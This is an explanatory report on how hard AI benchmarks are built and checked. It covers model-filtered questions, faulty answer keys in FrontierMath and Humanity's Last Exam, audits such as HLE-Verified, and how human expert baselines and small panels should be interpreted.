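A builder can roughly estimate how many of the surviving questions have wrong answer keys from the share of attempts that survive the filter and an assumed error rate among all attempts. About 19% of the attempts at writing questions for Humanity's Last Exam defeated the models. If 2% of all attempts had wrong keys, and all of those survived, they would have made up about 11% of the questions sent to reviewers. This is only an illustration, because nobody published the error rate among attempts, some attempts may have been new versions of the same question, and reviewers later rejected most of the questions they saw.

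In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report a related effect from experiments in which they filtered existing language tests using 18 different models. For two of the tests, they had separate labels from five people for each item. Filtering with stronger models generally left items on which those people had agreed less. Some of these items may have been mislabelled, but others may have been ambiguous or simply difficult, and the experiment provided no way to separate these cases.

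The most direct remedy is to have another expert solve each question that passes the filter, without seeing the answer key. In the main example, that means checking 240 questions instead of 1,000. If the experts caught 80% of the faulty questions and wrongly rejected 5% of the sound ones, 10 faulty and about 180 sound questions would remain, bringing the error rate back to about 5%.

Builders who can't afford to check every question can start with those where several models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key. On a short-answer question with many possible answers, independent mistakes seldom coincide, so agreement suggests either a wrong key or an error common to the models. An expert still has to decide which it is, because changing the key to match the models would reward any mistakes they share.

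Builders can also keep some questions that the models answered correctly. Putting 190 of these back into the main example would reduce the share of wrong keys from 21% to about 12%, since questions on which models match the key are mostly sound. The test would be easier but would cover more of its subject. Builders who offer a prize for defeating the models can also pay it only after another expert has reached the writer's answer. Otherwise, the prize rewards a wrong key as much as a clever question.

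### Do filtered tests favour some models over others?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to using a model to filter questions, even when every answer key is correct. They argue that a new model can do well on the filtered test by making different mistakes from the filter model, even if it doesn't make fewer.

Suppose a filter model fails 100 questions out of 1,000, and the builder keeps only those 100. Two new models also fail 100 each of the original 1,000. Although both are 90% accurate on the full set, the one that fails the same questions as the filter model scores 0% on the filtered test, while the one that fails 100 entirely different questions scores 100%.

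Bowman and Dahl add that filtering can remove whole skills from a test. If the filter model has mastered stoichiometry (working out the quantities in a chemical reaction), a filtered chemistry test may contain no stoichiometry, so a new model that is bad at it would lose no points. For the same reason, a score of 30% on the filtered test does not mean that a system can answer 30% of chemistry questions.

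Low scores are especially uninformative for the models used to filter the questions. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that anyone can construct a test on which a given model scores zero, as long as the model sometimes makes mistakes. The same method would work against a careful person if the labels depend partly on judgement.

Phang and colleagues tested these concerns. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions, then repeatedly dropped the questions that most of the classifiers got right. In one of their tests, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, choosing from three labels, so guessing gives about 33%. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

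The models' ranking also depended on which model was used to filter the questions. On questions filtered with its own base model, a model usually fell several places and never rose. In a separate test that people had written to make one particular model fail, that model scored clearly below chance.

Some results from the same experiment support filtering. Stronger filters made the questions harder for almost all the models, not only the one used as the filter. On two tests of common-sense reasoning, models that did better on the full version still tended to rank higher on the filtered one. Phang and colleagues also note that rankings become less stable when scores crowd together near chance. They used small models from 2021 or earlier, and most of their results concern the automatic filtering of existing questions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about exams written by specialists.

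A panel of different models should reduce the bias against any one of them. Humanity's Last Exam used up to six models, although four of the six came from OpenAI. Phan and colleagues report that on questions without images, o3-mini, which was not on the panel, scored 13.4%, while o1, which was, scored 7.8%. The newer o3-mini may have been better, or it may have gained from not having been used to choose the questions, so it is hard to tell from the scores alone whether a panel is fair.

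Another option is to keep replacing the model used as the filter. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a test that people wrote in three rounds. After each round, the researchers trained a new model, and in the next round people had to write questions that it got wrong. The researchers presented this as a moving target that would not saturate as quickly as a fixed test. However, a score from the third round is not directly comparable with one from the first, so a builder who renews questions this way has to retest older models on the new questions.

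Bowman and Dahl prefer accurate, representative tests that are hard or large enough to separate good systems. They estimate that separating systems with near-perfect scores can take hundreds of thousands of examples. Specialists are unlikely to write that many graduate-level questions, although volunteers can label that many everyday sentences.

Some filtering is therefore hard to avoid in expert-level tests, and the objection matters most for how people use the scores. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the scores of the models used to filter it. A small lead over a filter model is poor evidence of progress. Comparing two later models is safer, though a model descended from a filter model may inherit some of its mistakes.

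### Are the people who can write harder questions running out?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the supply of capable question writers will increasingly limit how well anyone can measure AI. In their model, a question's power to separate the best systems is φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*), where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the leading systems, and *z* is the degree to which developers have seen the question or trained towards it. φ is highest when θ equals *c*, because a question that all the leading systems answer correctly, or all fail, cannot separate them.

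As AI systems improve, benchmark questions have to get harder to stay useful. Esposito and Zhang say that writing them takes an unusual combination of deep knowledge of a field, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. They assume that the cost of a question rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty, and conclude that keeping a benchmark useful will become more and more expensive.

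The conclusion depends on the assumption, which Esposito and Zhang support with data on more than 1,000 professionals at micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. They earned more per hour at micro1 than in their main jobs. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

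This suggests that people who can do the hardest tasks are scarce, but it does not show that they are becoming scarcer. Showing that would require evidence that prices rose, or the number of able writers fell, over several years. The data come from a single company that sells this kind of labour, and they cover evaluation and training work in general, not benchmark question writing specifically. Humanity's Last Exam provides some evidence against scarcity, since its organisers received thousands more questions when they reopened submissions after its release.

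Each usable question could take longer to produce even with plenty of writers. Suppose each attempt at writing a question takes an hour. If one attempt in five produces a question the models fail, each surviving question takes five hours. If better models reduce that to one in fifty, it takes fifty hours, and a larger share of the surviving questions will have wrong answer keys. More elaborate tasks take far longer. ASI-Bench started with over 1,300 ideas and took more than 31,000 hours to produce 60 projects, or over 500 hours for each one kept.

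Esposito and Zhang also list contested answers as a typical feature of hard questions. This is a serious problem for a test with a fixed key, because a system may lose points for taking a reasonable side in a dispute. Their solution is to have several qualified experts deliberate over the answer, which adds to the cost.

In some fields, writers can create problems that they could not solve themselves. For example, a writer can multiply two very large prime numbers and ask a system to recover them from the product. The writer knows the answer without being able to factor the number, and anyone can check a solution by multiplication. According to Best of AI, the mathematician Evan Chen made a related point about FrontierMath, that the computing power available to AI systems lets writers design problems whose solutions are still easy to verify. Law and clinical medicine have few problems of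 this kind, so a writer usually has to work out the answer, and other specialists have to agree with it.

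## Measuring what people can do on the same test

When people take the same test as an AI system, their score depends on who they are, how much time they have, what resources they may use and how the organisers combine their answers.

### Choices that raise or lower a human score

The choice of experts often affects a human baseline most. GPQA's specialists scored nearly twice as high as specialists from other fields, so a baseline of "people with doctorates" could fall almost anywhere between the two groups' scores. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of whether AI can predict the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, avoids this problem by matching each participant to tasks in their own specialism. The participants were separate from the experts who built the test, and 74.4% of them held doctorates. They answered each question once unaided and once after reading background material,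 to match the conditions the AI models faced.

Experts' scores also depend on the time and tools they are given. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied how much AI helps novices with hard biology questions, and compared them with experts on four of the tests. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. A virologist who normally consults colleagues may therefore do worse on the test than at work. This is acceptable for a claim about what one person knows, but not for one about what a laboratory can do.

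The ban on AI is also becoming less realistic as fewer people work without it. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. A baseline without AI still shows what people can do alone, but builders who want to know whether people add anything to AI also need a group that is allowed to use it.

Pay and effort are easier to overlook. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined claims that AI had passed people at understanding language. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the best systems of the time outscored the human baseline on six. The people who took the test for one of those baselines earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while those who did so for several others earned $23.75. On another task, people got 18.2% of simple true-or-false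 judgements wrong, and nobody had reported their pay. Low pay doesn't prove that people were careless, but it makes a narrow AI lead hard to interpret.

People and systems had also answered different sets of questions. On one SuperGLUE task, the human score came from 100 questions, about 3% of the test, while the systems answered the whole test. If those 100 questions are harder than the rest, the human score is lower than it would be on the full test.

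Finally, organisers have to turn many people's answers into one number. SuperGLUE averaged individual scores for some tasks and took a majority vote for others. Suppose five people each answer 80% of questions correctly and make mistakes independently. Their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right 94% of the time. A system that scores 88% would beat the average but lose to the vote. Real people share some misconceptions, so voting usually helps less than this.

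Readers can judge these choices only if the organisers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, asks developers to state:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the organisers recruited them;
- the human results, and why the summary figure was chosen if it is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's;
- any differences between the human test and the AI test;
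- the conditions of the human test, including the resources people could use.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and give another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or experts' judgements. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three reports included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three. Declerck and colleagues also suggest that organisers publish each person's answers, so that readers can calculate the average, the best score and the majority vote themselves.

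### Epoch AI's FrontierMath competition

In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find out how well people do on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes about forty participants, exceptional undergraduates and people who had or were pursuing doctorates, in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours to answer 23 questions. Participants could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

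Seven questions were "general", meaning a strong undergraduate could attempt them. The other sixteen were "advanced" questions in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch chose these to suit the participants' backgrounds because it wanted to compare reasoning, and thought AI's much broader knowledge would otherwise decide the result. Teams earned two points for each advanced question they solved, one for each general question, and a bonus point for each area in which they solved something. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150 each.

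The teams solved 19% of the questions on average. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, which Epoch treated as the leading system on FrontierMath at the time, solved about 22%. At least one team solved 35%. Converted into questions, the results look like this:

| Human reference | Questions solved, out of 23 | Did o4-mini-medium, with 5, do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 4.4 | Yes |
| Top of the teams' usual range | 6 | No |
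| All eight teams combined | 8 | No |

A journalist could therefore report that AI had beaten teams of mathematicians or that mathematicians had beaten AI. The test had only 23 questions, and the model led the average team by about half a question, so Epoch AI sensibly called the two roughly equal. At least one team solved each question that the model solved.

The combined score favors people, because the eight teams together had eight chances at each question and the model had one. AI scores also rise with repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems on FrontierMath's hardest tier in each of two runs, but 17% when the runs were combined. A fair comparison would compare one team with one run, or eight teams with eight runs.

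In this case, the extra chances helped people less than independent attempts would have. If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each question, the eight teams together would have solved about 81% of them. They solved 35%, so the teams were mostly solving the same questions. On average, about four teams solved each of the eight questions that were solved at all. More teams of the same kind would probably have added little, but different specialists might have added more, since no team had experts in all four advanced areas.

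A lack of time probably held the teams back too. A team of four had 18 person-hours in total, or about 47 minutes per question. Participants who answered a later survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while the model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thought people might do substantially better with more time, and pointed to related work in which people kept improving after AI systems had levelled off.

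Epoch also tried to estimate how people would do on the whole benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath, so Epoch reweighted the results by difficulty. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. Epoch concluded that the most informative baseline was somewhere between 30% and 50%. But the same reweighting predicted a score of about 37% for o4-mini-medium, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark, and this gave Epoch reason to doubt the adjustment. If the human scores are inflated by the same factor, the corrected figures are about 15% and 27%.

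The competition is therefore weak evidence about FrontierMath as a whole, though it is useful evidence about the 23 questions and eight teams involved. It also took place before Epoch corrected the benchmark's many errors in June 2026. AI has improved greatly since the competition. Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the corrected version of the hardest tier in June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog.

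### Do experts score 90% on Humanity's Last Exam?

Articles about Humanity's Last Exam often say that human experts score about 90% in their own fields. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives the figure without a source. *AI Benchmark Explained*, a guide from the company IntuitionLabs, cites the exam's own paper and an article from Galileo, which sells AI evaluation software. That article, Bronsdon's *Why AI Still Score Low on Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), attributes "nearly 90%" to the benchmark's research findings.

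The paper itself contains no such result. It mentions 90% as the accuracy of AI models on MMLU, and it describes a gap between AI and the "expert human frontier" without giving a human score. The number could plausibly have come from a mix-up with MMLU, especially as MMLU's estimate for human experts was 89.8%, but none of these articles shows how it arose.

The later articles are not independent confirmation. Bronsdon puts the best models below 30% in one place and above 80% "on identical questions" in another. IntuitionLabs' updated August 2026 guide repeats the 90% figure but warns that the study reports no comparable overall human baseline. Zhang and colleagues gave some of the exam's questions to people, but only to novices, and stopped collecting answers early because some participants had found the questions online.

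So no known measurement supports the claim. It rests only on the reasonable expectation that specialists do well in their own field, and whether they do depends on how narrow the field is. The person who wrote the question about a hummingbird's tail bone presumably knew the answer, but another ornithologist might not.

There is also some evidence that 90% is too high. Expert reviewers audited a sample of 200 questions, and the question writers could defend their answers. From this audit, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public set, and on about 18% of the questions in biology, chemistry and health. An expert working alone would probably match the key less often than reviewers who could discuss each answer with its writer. This evidence is indirect, because reviewing a key is a different task from sitting an exam, but it makes an average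 of 90% hard to believe.

Giving each of 200 randomly chosen questions to a specialist who had not seen it before could settle this at moderate cost. If the true rate were 90%, the measured rate would usually be within about four percentage points of it. The organisers have already arranged two audits of that size.

### How much a small panel can show

A system that outscores all 36 experts tested may still score below a few experts who weren't tested.

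Let *p* be the share of all such experts who would outscore the system. If the 36 are a random sample, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − *p*)³⁶. The largest value of *p* that keeps this chance at 5% or more is the 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/36) ≈ 0.08

Even when a system beats all 36 experts tested, about 8% of experts could therefore still be better than it, or 800 people in a profession of 10,000. If two of the 36 had beaten the system, the headline could be that it outperformed 94% of experts, but the upper bound on the share who are better would be about 16%.

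The same formula gives the panel size needed for a stronger claim. Even one expert who beats the system raises the requirement considerably.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Experts needed if the system beats all of them | If one expert beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Better than half of experts | 5 | 8 |
| Better than 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Better than 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Better than 99% | 299 | 473 |

A sample of this kind cannot show that a system is better than everyone. In a field with only 60 specialists, the organisers could in principle test all 60, but in a large profession they would have to find and invite the people most likely to win. The chess match between IBM's Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov worked this way, and Declerck and colleagues contrast it with the vague human baselines common in language research.

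The calculation also assumes the panel was sampled at random, which is rarely true of expert panels. The best specialists are often the busiest and may turn down a day of exam questions for a modest fee. If they do, the true share of better experts could exceed the bound.

Luck in the scores causes a separate problem. On a 20-question test, a person who would get 60% right in the long run has a standard error of about 11 points, so an expert who is slightly better than the system will often score below it. The bound then applies to the share of experts who would outscore the system on a test of that length, which may be smaller than the share with greater ability. Fixing this requires more questions rather than more experts.

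For these reasons, "better than the typical expert" is usually the strongest claim a small panel can support. Five experts can be enough if they are typical, the test is long enough, and the system beats them all.

### EuroExec: experts ahead, by an uncertain margin

People still lead on some recent tests. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) report that people have a large lead on business decisions of the kind European executives make. At the company Sovrano AI, they recruited 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own work. In one example, a German grocery chain must choose between three plans for expanding into Italy without taking on too much debt.

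Each question comes with a checklist of 5 to 10 things that a good answer should do. Writers had to revise the question or checklist until an AI model's answers met, on average, no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts. Two experts then graded each response without knowing its source. They marked the checklist, rated five qualities such as reasoning and communication from 1 to 5, and ranked the responses by preference. A response counted as solving the question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and had an average rating of at least 3. Grading took more than 4,000 hours.

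The best of six AI models, Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions, followed by GPT-5.5 with 51.3%. The human experts solved 92.4%. But the human figure comes from only 33 questions, and the models did worse on those than on the full set:

| | Human experts, 33 questions | Fable 5, same 33 | Fable 5, all 413 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved | 92.4% | 39.4% | 56.9% |
| Checklist met | 94.9% | 54.8% | 61.9% |
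| Average rating, out of 5 | 4.33 | 4.04 | 4.14 |

Humans lead by 53 points on the same questions, compared with about 36 in the main results table. The table understates the lead because it uses different question sets.

The design also makes the lead look larger because the people who wrote the 33 human answers had written those questions and their checklists. The grocery question asks for a one-page memo recommending one of the plans, but its checklist includes a year-by-year breakdown of investment and a comparison with staying out of Italy. A capable executive who had never seen the checklist might leave these out, as the graded AI answer did. One grader gave that answer 5 out of 5 for actionability and communication but credited it with only two of the eight checklist items.

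The ratings fit this explanation. Human answers were 40 points ahead of Fable 5 on the checklist but only 0.29 points ahead on the five-point scale. The graders also ranked the human answer first 74% of the time, so the experts' lead is probably real. But some of that preference may reflect the checklist, since the same graders used it to mark the answers. The writers' revisions had also selected for questions that an AI model, but not necessarily people, answered poorly.

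Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that having so few human answers makes some results harder to interpret. A better baseline would give each question to a second expert in the same specialism who had not seen the checklist. Without that baseline, EuroExec shows that these models fall short of what the question writers wanted, but not how often an ordinary executive would meet the same standard.

### When every participant scores near the floor

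As questions get harder, human scores fall towards zero, or towards chance on a test where people can guess. Scores that low can no longer rank the participants, but they can still help explain a system's score.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested whether an AI judge could predict which of two versions of a web page had done better in an experiment with real visitors. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of such experiments made the same kind of prediction for 50 past cases. The organisers excluded anyone who had studied the published collection of cases, because they might have remembered the results. The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and their most confident answers were right 49.3% of the time.

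The AI judge did better. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the true results and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.31 on the half of cases it answered rather than skipped. The practitioners scored −0.01 on their confident answers. If the cases were not in the judge's training data, its score suggests that the outcomes were partly predictable and that the practitioners had not learned from experience how to predict them. Without the human result, a reader might have taken 0.31 for a poor score.

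A majority vote of the fifteen practitioners was right in 24 of the 50 cases. Voting can reveal weak knowledge that individual scores hide. If each practitioner had been right 55% of the time, with independent mistakes, the majority would have been right about 65% of the time. The paper attributes the failure to errors the practitioners shared, but random guessing by each person would produce the same result.

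Low scorers can also serve as a control group. In the biology study, novices with only the internet got about 5% of answers right, and access to AI raised this to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to record their best guess at regular intervals, which, unlike a single score at the end, can show whether people improve with more time. Participants without AI barely improved, which suggests that they lacked knowledge more than time.

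Builders can include easier questions from the same subjects to help explain very low scores. If ten specialists solve most of the easier questions but none of the hard ones, the hard ones are probably beyond them under those conditions. If they fail both, the organisers may have recruited the wrong specialists or given them too little time or reason to try.

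## Checking the answer key when experts can be wrong

Graders count an answer that differs from the answer key as the system's mistake. This is usually fair while systems know much less than the specialists who wrote the key. Once systems know as much or more, many of the differences come from the specialists' mistakes.

### How wrong keys lower and distort scores

Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key and *a* the probability that a system answers a question correctly. If the system never repeats the key's mistakes, its expected score is about:

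(1 − *e*) × *a*

A system that answers every question correctly scores 1 − *e*, so that is the real maximum. With *e* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.9, the score is 63%. A reader who trusts the key would think the system gets more than one in three questions wrong, when it gets one in ten wrong.

The next table keeps the error rate at 30% and changes only the system's ability.

| True accuracy | Score | Correct answers that graders reject, as a share of all questions | The same, as a share of apparent failures |
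|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 6% | 7% |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 23% |
| 90% | 63% | 27% | 73% |
| 100% | 70% | 30% | 100% |

Nearly all of the weakest system's answers that are marked wrong really are wrong, so its developers have little reason to question the answer key. For a system with 90% accuracy, almost three-quarters of the answers marked wrong are correct.

Systems sometimes repeat the experts' mistakes, for example because both learned from the same textbooks. If a system matches a share *m* of the wrong keys, its score is (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*, where *a* is now its accuracy on the sound questions. Suppose again that 30% of the keys are wrong. A system that answers 90% of the sound questions correctly and matches no wrong keys scores 63%. A weaker system that answers 80% of the sound questions correctly but matches half of the wrong keys scores 56% + 15% = 71% and ranks higher.

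That reversal needs a very faulty key. If 5% of its answers are wrong, matching them adds at most 5 points to a system's score, while a ten-point lead on the sound questions adds 9.5. But a two-point lead adds only 1.9 points, and the weaker system could overcome it by matching more than 38% of the wrong answers if the stronger system matched none. A key with a few errors can therefore separate a strong system from a weak one but may put two leading systems in the wrong order.

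### Faults that a careful reader can miss

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, for *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (2026). One problem asks for the pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs: (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 answered that the solutions are all pairs for which *m*² + *n*² = 5(*mn* − 1). These include (9, 2), since 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17, so the key was incomplete. The AI model that graded the answer was instructed to treat the key as correct, and it marked GPT-5's answer wrong.

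An answer key can also fail because the question is badly worded. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected the wording of one of its public FrontierMath problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, several models had solved the problem as written and so had given a different answer from the one its author intended.

People often overlook such faults when they read a question without solving it. A mathematician with doctoral-level training had gone through all of Omni-MATH twice, looking for problems that nobody could solve or grade. Two mathematicians later examined 100 cases where two automatic graders disagreed about GPT-5's answers. The dataset was at fault in 14 of them. Eleven had wrong or incomplete reference answers, which the first check had not covered, and three had unclear questions. Ballon and colleagues note that the ambiguity in those three became apparent only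 when someone tried to solve them. Graders are more likely to disagree about faulty problems, so the 14% can't be taken as the error rate for the whole set.

Publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it either. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the first public FrontierMath example made no sense as stated. Apparently nobody had reported the flaw, although the problem's author agreed as soon as someone did.

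### FrontierMath: from one problem in twenty to 42%

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, second reviewers checked a random sample of the problems, and Epoch reported errors in about one in twenty. Its later article, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, gave the release estimate as 7% and assumed 10% to be cautious. The true error rate turned out to be at least four times as high.

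Part of the explanation may be how Epoch counted errors. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. Two wrong answers give an error rate of about 6%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. If the missing assumptions were in six other problems and also count as errors, the rate rises to 23% and the upper limit to about 40%. With this broader definition, Epoch would have seen that the true error rate could be several times its estimate.

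On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before it published new scores. Version 2 followed on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives these figures:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
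| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Problems that Epoch corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Problems that Epoch removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share of version 1 with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

About a third of the 350 problems, or roughly 117, were flagged in the May announcement. Epoch eventually corrected or removed 147, so at least 30 or so were not among those flagged in May. It removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems but fewer than 2% of the others, which suggests that errors in research-level problems are harder to repair.

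Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that correcting them raised scores across the board but left the models' ranking similar. Before the correction, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. After the correction, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

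Because these are different models, the increase reflects both better mathematics and a better key. The score formula shows roughly how much the key could explain. If no system could earn a point on a faulty problem, the highest possible score on version 1 was about 57% on Tiers 1–3 and 62% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, would then have solved about 87% of the sound problems there, the same share as Fable 5 solved after the correction. On Tier 4 it would have solved about 61%, well behind Fable 5. The 87% and 61% are upper estimates, because some errors may not have stopped a model from matching the key.

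Errors in the answer key can also be mistaken for limits of the models. In the article on what was within reach, Epoch AI pooled many runs of many models and found that together they had solved 57% of the problems at least once. It guessed that the total would stay below 70% however many times the same models were run. The later correction suggests that only about 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were sound. The two figures probably match partly by coincidence, since the models may have failed some sound problems and matched the key on some faulty ones. But many of the problems that seemed beyond the models' ability were probably faulty.

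### How many keys are wrong in Humanity's Last Exam?

Estimates of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam depend heavily on who checked the questions and what they counted as wrong. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for science, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions using human experts and an AI agent that searches scientific literature. It estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers.

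One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the answer in the key was oganesson. Physicists had by then made only an atom or two of it, and it decays in about a millisecond. FutureHouse objected that such atoms are hardly part of the Earth's matter, and that theory predicts oganesson would be neither a gas nor noble. The question writer could reply that oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table. A question like this is hard because readers have to guess which definition the writer meant.

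The exam's makers responded with a targeted review of biology, chemistry and health, which produced the figure of about 18% for expert disagreement with the key. The two results are not directly comparable, because they cover different sets of questions, and because FutureHouse asked whether the literature contradicted an answer, while the makers' reviewers could hear the question writers' defence. But both figures are too high to treat a gap of a few points between two models in these subjects as meaningful without checking the questions behind it. Phan and colleagues had said they hoped to revise the exam continuously, and the team later launched HLE-Rolling, which it updates with new questions and in response to criticism.

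The largest audit came in February 2026, from Zhai, Wang and colleagues, in *HLE-Verified*. They worked at Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, and they sorted all 2,500 questions into three groups:

- 668 questions that they kept without changes;
- 1,143 questions that they revised;
- 689 questions that they left as uncertain, with a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

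In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, and internal experts weighed all the evidence. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs that kept the question's original purpose, and internal experts chose or combined them.

Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which graders don't use, so fewer than 1,143 keys were wrong. The scores give a better estimate. On text-only questions where the auditors had changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. On all text-only questions, it rose by 9.95 points. Unchanged questions contribute almost nothing to the gain, so the changed ones must make up about 26% of all text-only questions (9.95 / 38.0). Most of the other models' results imply nearly the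 same share.

The paper reports average gains of 7–10 points overall and 30–40 points on the faulty questions. The rankings changed less than the scores. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 remained the top three overall, in that order, though Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained about as much as the other models, so the results show no obvious favouritism.

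Some corrections are open to dispute. One question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target would accept a proposal if both were the same model. The original answer was below 1, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who has measured the rate on real hardware might still prefer the original answer. A better fix would be to state in the question whether to ignore rounding.

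The uncertain group partly reflects which subjects the auditors could check. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and were cautious elsewhere. Among the questions they had not approved at first, they marked as uncertain roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities. Dropping all the uncertain questions gives the exam a more reliable answer key, but it also raises the share of mathematics questions and lowers the share of history questions.

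These audits imply that the highest valid score on the original exam is between about 74% and 85%. The lower limit holds if the 26% is right, and the upper limit comes from the makers' own estimate that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the keys.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now classes the original exam as a legacy test. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists HLE-Diamond in the company's main index instead. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 open-answer questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and counts for 10% of the index. Its scores are not comparable with scores on the full exam, and their meaning depends on how the compilers chose the questions. If specialists confirmed each answer in the key, the highest valid score should be close to 100%. If the compilers kept questions on which strong models agreed with the key, they would also have removed some sound questions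 that are too hard for those models.

### When the system is more reliable than the key

As a system improves, it disagrees with the answer key less often, and specialists who check the disagreements find that a larger share come from errors in the key. Suppose that 5% of the key's answers are wrong and that the system never gives those wrong answers. A system that answers half of the questions correctly disagrees with the key on about 53% of them, and the key is wrong in about 10% of those cases. A system that answers 98% correctly disagrees on about 7%, and the key is wrong in about 72% of those cases.

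This makes AI very useful for finding errors, but it also tempts auditors to accept a model's answer without solving the question themselves. The key may then move closer to the models' answers, including their mistakes.

Suppose 50 of a test's 1,000 questions have wrong keys. The leading models all give the same answers. They are wrong on 20 questions where the key is right, and they give the same wrong answer as the key on 15 of the 50 where it is wrong. They answer the rest correctly. The auditors review only the 55 questions on which the models disagree with the key. They correct 35 wrong keys, but they also replace 10 right ones because the models' explanations persuade them.

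| | Original key | Key after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 50 | 25 |
| Score of the leading models | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Score of a system that makes no mistakes | 95.0% | 97.5% |

The auditors halved the number of wrong answers in the key, but the leading models now rank above a system that answers every question correctly. Every wrong answer left in the key matches the models' answer, so repeating the same audit would not reveal any more errors.

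Such drift could explain a pattern in the results of *HLE-Verified*, since the auditors used models' answers as part of their evidence. The results imply that GPT-5.2 answered 52% of the repaired questions correctly but only about 40% of the untouched ones. For xAI's Grok 4.1, the figures are 43% and about 24%. But the repaired questions may simply be easier. The exam's model filter let in some ordinary questions only because their keys were wrong. Once repaired, these would be easier than questions that had passed the filter by being hard. The untouched group also contains the uncertain questions, and some of their keys are probably still wrong, which would lower the models' scores on that group. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

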